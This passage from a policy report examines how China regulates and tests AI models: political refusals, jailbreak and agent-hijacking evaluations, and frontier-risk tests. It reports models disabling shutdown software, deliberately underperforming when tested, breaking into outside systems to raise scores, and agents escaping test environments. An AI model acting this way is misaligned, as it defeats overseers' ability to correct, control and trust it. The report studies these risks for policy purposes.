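Adding a few questions on severe misuse to the existing tests would not be enough, because the pass mark is averaged over many risks. That suits content such as insults or pornography, where a few failures do limited harm. But if 50 questions in a list of 2,000 covered one severe risk, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could give a dangerous answer to all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

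Even a 95% refusal rate can be too low if people can keep trying. If a model refused each request for help with a weapon 95% of the time, and every attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined person would also reword the question, which could improve their odds.

The 2024 document partly addressed this problem: companies were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. With only three attempts, the chance of success in this example falls to 14%. Under the 2025 standard, companies set the limit themselves and announce the rule to users. The suspension rule, like the content filters, applies to political questions as well as dangerous ones.

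### Severe risks in the governance frameworks

Severe risks feature much more prominently in a series of advisory documents that began with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework's drafters wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version, in September 2025, described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before AI tries to compete for control, and added the principle of "preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

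The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September under the CAC's guidance. One passage describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. Another warns that a person could carry out a complex cyberattack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) could start an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task. The framework also warns that AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control, and calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

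TC260's framework also covers risks to state interests. It counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that the framework also covers "cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideological security. It argues that American policymakers fear technology escaping from humans, while Chinese policymakers fear it escaping from the order of the state and society. This contrast is too sharp, since the Chinese drafters plainly fear both.

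The framework is guidance, not mandatory law. In an interview carried by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can still measure a company against. A company therefore has some reason to follow it, but less than if regulators had set a minimum score for resisting misuse.

Officials admit that testing is incomplete. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, quotes Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre as saying that regular professional tests are urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a state institute for internet research, describes a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators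 review them and make spot checks.

These layers could partly solve the problem of dishonest subordinates. A company might hide a bad result, or a tester might collude with the company, but neither could be sure that a regulator wouldn't repeat the test. Like the automatic air monitors, the layers would give the central government more honest reports without creating independent scrutiny.

The framework contains one argument for outside scrutiny. TC260 criticizes closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, because their safety mechanisms are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. This criticism is convenient for China because leading American companies keep their models closed, while Chinese developers have promoted downloadable ones. But the reasoning applies to any company, so a Chinese researcher who wanted to examine a domestic chatbot could quote it.

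### New rules for agents and artificial companions

China has started to move from advice towards binding rules on severe risks from AI agents. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as promoting both safety and wider use. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say.

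According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents used in fields such as health care and public safety will be subject to mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while companies using agents in low-risk fields will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan a national platform that gives each agent a digital identity so that they can trace it. This might help investigators find the owner of an agent that had attacked a hospital, but it could equally help the police find someone who used an agent to distribute leaflets.

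By September 2026, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that it would be the first in the world. That month, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. If the final standard includes tests that measure this behaviour, companies will have to pass a test for loss of control for the first time.

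Companies have also made voluntary promises. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes a convention that 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, released on 4 November. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group. The convention's eight measures include verifying AI agents, strengthening cybersecurity and protecting users, but also speeding up the use of agents in manufacturing and commerce.

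In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on AI that imitates a human companion, and these took effect on 15 July. The measures require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that they apply to services offering sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants.

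The measures appear to have changed products quickly. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customized features in their popular chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, as the date approached. The companies may have had other reasons. Doubao's stated reason was "product adjustment", and an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought both companies also wanted to spend less on a business with poor commercial prospects. Some users complained on Weibo about losing a long-term companion. The case concerns emotional dependence more than politics or catastrophe, and it suggests that Chinese regulators can impose burdens on large companies to address an ordinary consumer harm.

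### What the state, users and the public learn

The table brings these rules together by asking who receives each kind of information.

| Information | Source of the duty or plan | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment report | 2024 document, used in filing | The oversight authority |
| Algorithm filings and security assessments for AI companions | 2026 interim measures, binding | The authorities |
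| Digital identities of AI agents | 2026 guidelines, planned | A national registration platform |
| Complaints about a service | 2024 document and 2025 standard | The company |
| A service's purpose and suitable users | 2024 document and 2025 standard | The public |
| A service's limits, a summary of its models and algorithms, and the personal data it collects | 2024 document and 2025 standard | Users |
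| Labels on AI-made content | 2025 labelling standard, mandatory | Viewers, and software that reads the hidden data |
| An agent's autonomous decisions | 2026 guidelines | Users |
| Warnings about security flaws | State cybersecurity agencies | The public, when the agencies publish them |

A full inventory would also include the rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents and the AI provision added to the Cybersecurity Law.

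Several of these duties are useful to ordinary people. Someone who sees a label on a video of a bank manager asking for money may avoid a fraud. Under the 2025 standard, users must be able to stop a company from training its models on what they type. If the option is in a menu, users should be able to reach it within four clicks. Companies must get people's consent before training on their personal information. Parents must be able to set limits on a service meant for children.

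State agencies sometimes publish information about dangerous software too. Xinhua reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, during two weeks of April 2026. State agencies had already issued a series of warnings about it, according to the same report. These warnings probably helped many users. They also show that the government can publicize a technical danger when it wants to, although warning about OpenClaw was easier than warning about a product on which Chinese officials had staked their reputation.

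A company must give people a way to complain, set rules for handling complaints and keep to a time limit, but it doesn't have to publish how many complaints it received or what they were about. People harmed by the same fault could all complain and get a prompt reply without learning about one another, as with the welfare claimants who each received a private letter.

In the pollution experiment, public complaints worked much better than private ones, which suggests that an AI company may also be slower to act if it receives only private complaints. Users can still post about a fault on social media, but the standard doesn't protect them if they do.

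Similarly, users learn about a service's limits only in general terms. A company can state that its chatbot makes mistakes without revealing that it gave unsafe answers to 9% of the test questions. The authorities could compare this figure across companies if they collected it, but customers could not. Commercial secrecy may explain why customers don't get the figure, though cost is unlikely to. Regulators may also fear that detailed results would help people get around the filters, but a single overall percentage would hardly help anyone do that.

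### Political control or a wider safety system

These rules can be read as treating safety chiefly as political control. The main standard applies mainly to services that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Its first listed risk is incitement against the state, and companies must prepare more keywords for the group of risks that includes it than for any other group. A company can pass every test without showing that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon. On this reading, the frameworks' warnings about loss of control matter much less than the tests companies run.

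Alternatively, Chinese regulators may have started with the tools and worries they already had, and may now be applying the same system to severe risks. The warnings have become more specific in each version of the framework. A policy from three powerful government bodies included them in May 2026, and by September officials were drafting a mandatory standard. The methods companies developed for content control, such as question lists and trained refusals, could also help prevent severe misuse.

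The first reading better describes the tests of late 2026, while the second describes the direction of policy. But the first overlooks that about three-quarters of the listed risks are ordinary harms to customers, companies and other people. A government that cared only about censorship would have had little reason to make companies check for age discrimination or leaked trade secrets. The second reading still depends on plans. The case for it would be much stronger if the mandatory standard on agents set pass marks for tests of whether they resist shutdown or escape a test environment, and much weaker if companies only had to promise "controllability".

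Who can see the results matters more for the theory of coordination goods than which of these readings is correct. An autocrat has reason to protect himself from a rogue AI system as well as from protesters, so the theory is compatible with either reading. A Chinese rule that let outsiders choose their own tests and publish their findings would be harder to explain with the theory. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

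The phrase "outside testing" could allow more openness. TC260 lists supervision by society among the ways to govern AI, alongside government regulation and industry self-discipline. The third parties who verify a company's results would start to provide independent scrutiny if they could publish failures. If they may report failures only to the company and the regulator, the public would learn very little, even if China extended its tests to every severe risk in the framework.

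## Tests of Chinese models: political refusals and protection against severe misuse

Tests show that Chinese AI models refuse many political questions that American models answer, and that several of the same models have weak protection against misuse and have helped testers with tasks useful for hacking. The tests do much less to show that autocracy is to blame for the weak protection, because some Western companies do no better and the newest Chinese models have improved.

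### Questions that Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

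When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, a 2025 DeepSeek model about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The four Chinese models average about 35%, but the average is 26% without BaiChuan and 43% without ChatGLM. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and also found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models researchers include.

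Pan and Xu also found that 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they could score. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Users can see that a refusal leaves something out, but they may not notice that a biography is false. American models also make things up, however, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily the result of censorship.

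Western companies also restrict political answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 comparison of how models answer questions about political figures, found that the consumer version of Google's Gemini refused unusually often because of its safety filters. Models from Chinese companies refused more selectively, declining more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions.

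### Regulation or training data

A Chinese company may train its model to refuse, or add a filter, because the rules require it. But the model could also have learned from a Chinese internet where censors had already removed much of the relevant material. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to see how much each of these could explain.

When asked the same questions in English, the Chinese models refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This weakens the explanation that the refusals come from training data, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another. Language seems to matter more in some models than in others. When CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about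 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

Pan and Xu then looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects people could look up on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so general caution or poor engineering can't explain most of the gap. Censored training data could still explain it, because the Chinese internet has the least information about the subjects that censors remove. The refusal count can't show whether it does, because it includes replies such as "I do not know" as well as "I cannot".

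ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. That timing might explain why it refused less, but so might its development at a university, and it is only one model.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. But they cite the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, which describes companies improving their filters to block political and pornographic content more accurately. At least some of the filtering is therefore a response to official pressure.

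Some censorship probably enters models through training data, and not only in China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that could tell sanitized from unsanitized Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship bias in every model tested. Fortune (2026) discusses a *Nature* study of Chinese media in an open-source training dataset, and cautions that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

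### Requests to organize

In a more precise experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a model the same political request several times, changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Gaps in training data are a poor explanation, because a model needs few facts about a country to help someone draft an invitation to a march. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which stage of development produced the result.

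The requests also varied in whether they would help people act together and whether they favoured the government. The first made more difference. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. King and colleagues found a very similar pattern in 2011, when censors deleted posts about protests and crowds whichever side the posts took.

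But the models were less selective than those censors and refused some criticism of the government that had nothing to do with organizing. Liu and colleagues tie this to incentives. A company can get into trouble for an answer its model should have refused, but it gains little by letting criticism through. If chatbots refuse too much as a result, a ruler could miss some of the complaints that are useful in Lorentzen's model.

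Refusals are also harder for outsiders to notice than deleted posts. Researchers can count the posts missing from a website, but only the person who asked a chatbot a question sees the refusal.

Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request, so a high refusal rate does not show that a filter is hard to evade. Researchers usually test political filters by asking plain questions, but they test safeguards against weapons misuse by trying to defeat them. Comparing the two sets of results therefore makes political filters look stronger than they are.

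### Effects on other answers

Political filters can block harmless requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong, though this is only an anecdote. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an older ChinaTalk assessment, concluded that censorship had not stopped leading Chinese chatbots from answering other open-ended questions well. Chinese developers have since built some of the world's most capable downloadable models, so filtering has not visibly held back general ability.

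Both kinds of evidence could fail to reveal a narrower side effect. For instance, a model that usually writes good software might write less secure software when a prompt mentions Tibet. Researchers could check by giving the model the same programming task many times, with and without the political detail, and counting the security flaws. A difference would show that political content affects the code, but they would still need to find out whether the filter caused it.

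### American tests of resistance to misuse

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 with 50 common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models blocked at least some. A model that blocks about 6% of jailbreaks could still miss all 50 by chance, but R1's protection was clearly very weak.

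That September, CAISI published a broader evaluation. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

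R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In December, CAISI also called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The model therefore combined strong political filtering with weak protection against misuse, but there is no sign that strengthening one weakened the other. DeepSeek may have improved both by putting more work into refusal training.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable such model when it came out in June 2026. Its protection depended heavily on the task:

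- It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose in cyber operations, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused during 10 longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, where nothing in the wording was openly malicious.
- It answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese models.
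- None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also withstood attacks designed specifically for it better than other open-weight models, though not as well as closed American ones.

The first two results suggest that GLM-5.2 had learned to recognize malicious wording better than dangerous work. Distinguishing dangerous work from legitimate work is hard for any developer, because people who defend computer networks also need to build and study attacks. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

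Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did no better. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They gave it a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. The best American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

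### How fair the comparison is

CAISI works for a government that competes with China. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI is also the main government contact for American AI companies. According to Hsiao, the US government reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of advanced models. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July. If officials publish the faults of foreign models but keep those of American models confidential, readers will get a distorted picture even if every number is right.

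Critics have questioned how CAISI presents its results. Hartford, a developer who defends DeepSeek, says the 2025 report blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which doesn't. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre has a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap between the two countries has stayed fairly constant.

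These criticisms concern privacy and capability, and they do little to undermine the jailbreak results. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. It also reported favorable results for GLM-5.2, which an evaluator interested only in propaganda might have left out. But it keeps its safeguard questions private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

A more serious difficulty is that, in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards and the Chinese models without them. These safeguards include separate programs that can block dangerous requests and answers. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, and an attacker with a downloaded copy would face the same lack of protection, so the comparison is useful for judging danger. It is weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers trained their models badly, and CAISI notes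 that Z.ai's own service might perform differently.

### Tests made in China

Chinese researchers test for severe risks too. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones of increasing danger. None of the recent models it evaluated reached a red zone, and all stayed in the green zone for cyber offence.

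That was in July 2025, and the cyber result is now out of date. The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses more complex cyber scenarios and tests ways of reducing the risks found. It focuses on five areas and does not update the assessments of biological and chemical risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a team from several Beijing institutions, is another set of tests for frontier risks.

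Concordia AI regularly compares the safety of models from different developers. In its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it said its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models it had evaluated.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, published results on a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of the 34 evaluations, including scenarios involving blackmail. But when it was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.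 The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites technical papers from Chinese laboratories that describe agents exploiting network access or crashing internal systems. He traces this to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. The American company OpenAI identified the same problem as a main reason its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the Chinese papers described an incident that serious, though laboratories can choose what to disclose.

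Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch. The 857 models average about 95 per company, so they presumably include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would document separately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

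### Ratings of companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of reviewers to grade companies on their safety practices. The table shows some of the grades from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
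| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, much higher than the other two groups. Comparing Chinese AI with only these three American leaders will therefore exaggerate the difference between the countries.

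The grades in each subject match what China's rules cover quite well. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta, xAI and Mistral on current harms, and Chinese regulation covers many ordinary harms to users. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which the required tests barely cover.

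These grades assess companies rather than measure models. A company that tests carefully but publishes little could get a poor grade, which may disadvantage Chinese companies in particular.

### Why protection against misuse is weaker

Protection against biological weapons or cyberattacks resembles a standard public good, so the theory of coordination goods does not predict that an autocrat will neglect it. The theory does predict a shortage of independent scrutiny, which might weaken protection indirectly if companies fix fewer problems when nobody can embarrass them. But Meta, xAI and Mistral operate in countries with a free press and still received poor grades, so independent scrutiny is not enough by itself.

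A simpler explanation is that companies work on what regulators test. China's required tests cover political questions but not weapons, so a company with limited money would sensibly work on its political answers first. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. The Chinese government would still be partly responsible, since it chose what to test, but it could change the tests without giving up any political control.

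A late start probably matters too, although not every Chinese company was late to build models. Z.ai released its first large language model in 2021, before ChatGPT, but its safety work may have developed later. Chinese models' protection against misuse has improved since 2025 while China's political system has stayed the same, so at least part of the earlier weakness had another cause.

Open weights explain only part of the gap. One of the American models in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, gpt-oss, also has open weights. If the 8% figure for American models is a simple average that includes gpt-oss, then it complied with at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three models refused everything, which is far below DeepSeek's 94%. A developer can therefore train an open-weight model to resist common jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek did.

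Such training has limits, because people who download a model can remove its tendency to refuse. Political filters are vulnerable in the same way. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, an American company that sells customized models, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

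By letting companies release open weights, the Chinese government gives up little political control at home but much of its ability to prevent misuse. It mainly needs political filters to work on services inside China, where providers can add more filters and erase conversations, as Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot do. Some Chinese users could run an unfiltered copy at home, but most people won't have the equipment or the patience. Protection against misuse, however, has to work on every copy in the world, because one capable attacker with an altered model could do great harm.

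Officials may accept this because open models help Chinese companies win users abroad, rather than out of indifference to catastrophe. At least one developer, Z.ai, is working on the problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), its joint project with Concordia AI, addresses the risks of open-weight models specifically. A fair test of whether autocracy itself weakens protection would compare Chinese and Western open-weight models of similar ability and cost, with the same safeguards switched on or off.

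## Who does AI safety work in China and what they may publish

Much of China's best-known AI safety work takes place in universities, state-backed laboratories and institutes under ministries, though companies and small research groups also contribute. Some of these bodies have published unflattering results about Chinese models, so the authorities don't suppress all scrutiny. But the clearest examples concern companies' products. China's rules on software flaws also show how the state can collect researchers' findings while limiting whom else they may tell.

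### A safety institute without its own staff

China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the industry ministry. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's listed address was at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

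CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. China was not part of the international network of safety institutes when the network began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as a way to join. CnAISDA's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in its English name.

Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had hoped to become the national institute. The government avoided choosing between them by bringing them together in a network. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the network's most prominent champion, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not tell which department had given that support, so it is hard to know who could stop the network from publishing something.

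At the launch, CnAISDA shared a document calling for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. It also calls for joint action against disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, goals that could justify content control. The document calls for research institutions, companies and governments to share more safety information, but doesn't mention sharing it with the public.

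The network has gained some prominence inside China. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the network hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* sees obstacles to the network turning its ambition into influence.

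### Who tests models and who hears the results

CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues report that these institutions test whether models give answers that might harm China's national image and whether they help with making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

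A ministry institute can publish unfavorable test results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes new tests in which CAICT, one such institute, found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. However, such a finding embarrasses a particular company only if the tester names the models that failed.

Companies also have some choice about whether CAICT examines them. Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments. A developer that expected a poor result could decline to register, unless officials or customers pressed it to take part. Another institute under the industry ministry has recruited companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The companies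 help design the test, but the institute decides which of them may join.

Smaller groups have gone further and published results about named companies. Fangcun AI, for example, reported that a DeepSeek model often disabled the software meant to shut it down. In July 2026, Concordia AI, whose reports compare developers, launched a new version of its public risk-monitoring platform at the World AI Conference, as multiple models crossed a key threshold. President Xi attended the conference, and officials could easily have kept the launch out of an event this important to the state if they had objected to such comparisons.

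These publications are good evidence against the strong claim that an autocracy will suppress all independent scrutiny of AI. They better fit Lorentzen's account, in which the ruler tolerates criticism of subordinates and companies. None of them concerns police surveillance systems, court software or the army's use of AI, where, under the theory, tolerance should be much lower.

Companies sometimes publish warnings about their own models too. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners would get access in the meantime. The warning may have been sincere, but it also advertised the model's abilities. A company has less reason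 to publish a fault that makes its product look bad.

### Counting papers and money

The available figures cover research output better than spending. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months. It identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial share of these papers.

That is enough people to sustain a research community, but it doesn't show who pays them or whether they could continue if the state lost interest. The paper counts also don't show how much China spends on control-oriented AI safety compared with research on catastrophic AI risk, and CnAISDA's budget is not available. Even full accounts from an institute like CAICT might not separate the two, because one evaluation team can test for both political content and dangerous chemistry.

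### What prominent researchers say

Chinese scientists have warned strongly about catastrophic AI risk, including inside China. At the World AI Conference in 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has publicly praised his work.

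Other prominent figures have spoken openly about AI safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and warned the UN Security Council about that risk. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and directs an institute that works like a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the government, led the drafting of a Chinese paper that described AI safety as a global public good.

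This openness isn't surprising, because a warning that AI might destroy humanity doesn't accuse any Chinese official of anything. China's leaders have themselves talked about "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Eminent scientists with government posts also have more protection than a doctoral student would. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally party officials and that research priorities align with national objectives. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists.

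Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues judged that the experts behind CnAISDA were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The theory of coordination goods leaves out this motive. A ruler may pay for safety research because it brings prestige abroad, even if he doubts the danger is real. Such support could disappear if other countries lost interest, but it could also give sincere researchers time to persuade the ruler.

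In an article about the launch of CnAISDA, Fu Ying acknowledged that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to detect. Her argument favours outside scrutiny, but the benefit depends on people being free to look for problems and to tell others what they find. China's rules for ordinary software show how the state can restrict people's freedom to share their findings.

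### The 2021 rules on software flaws

Hackers often break into computers through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software. Independent researchers find many of them. They usually tell the software's maker privately, wait for a repair, and then publish. Google's researchers, for example, normally give a company 90 days and then publish even if it hasn't fixed the flaw, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

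Chinese authorities began restricting this exchange before 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) reports that the public security ministry stopped experts from travelling to foreign hacking competitions in 2017. The head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

In July 2021, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the internet regulator issued rules on managing flaws in "network products", a term that covers hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) includes a machine translation of the full text. The table gives the rules' main provisions and their likely effects.

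| Provision | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days | The state often learns of the flaw before there is a repair |
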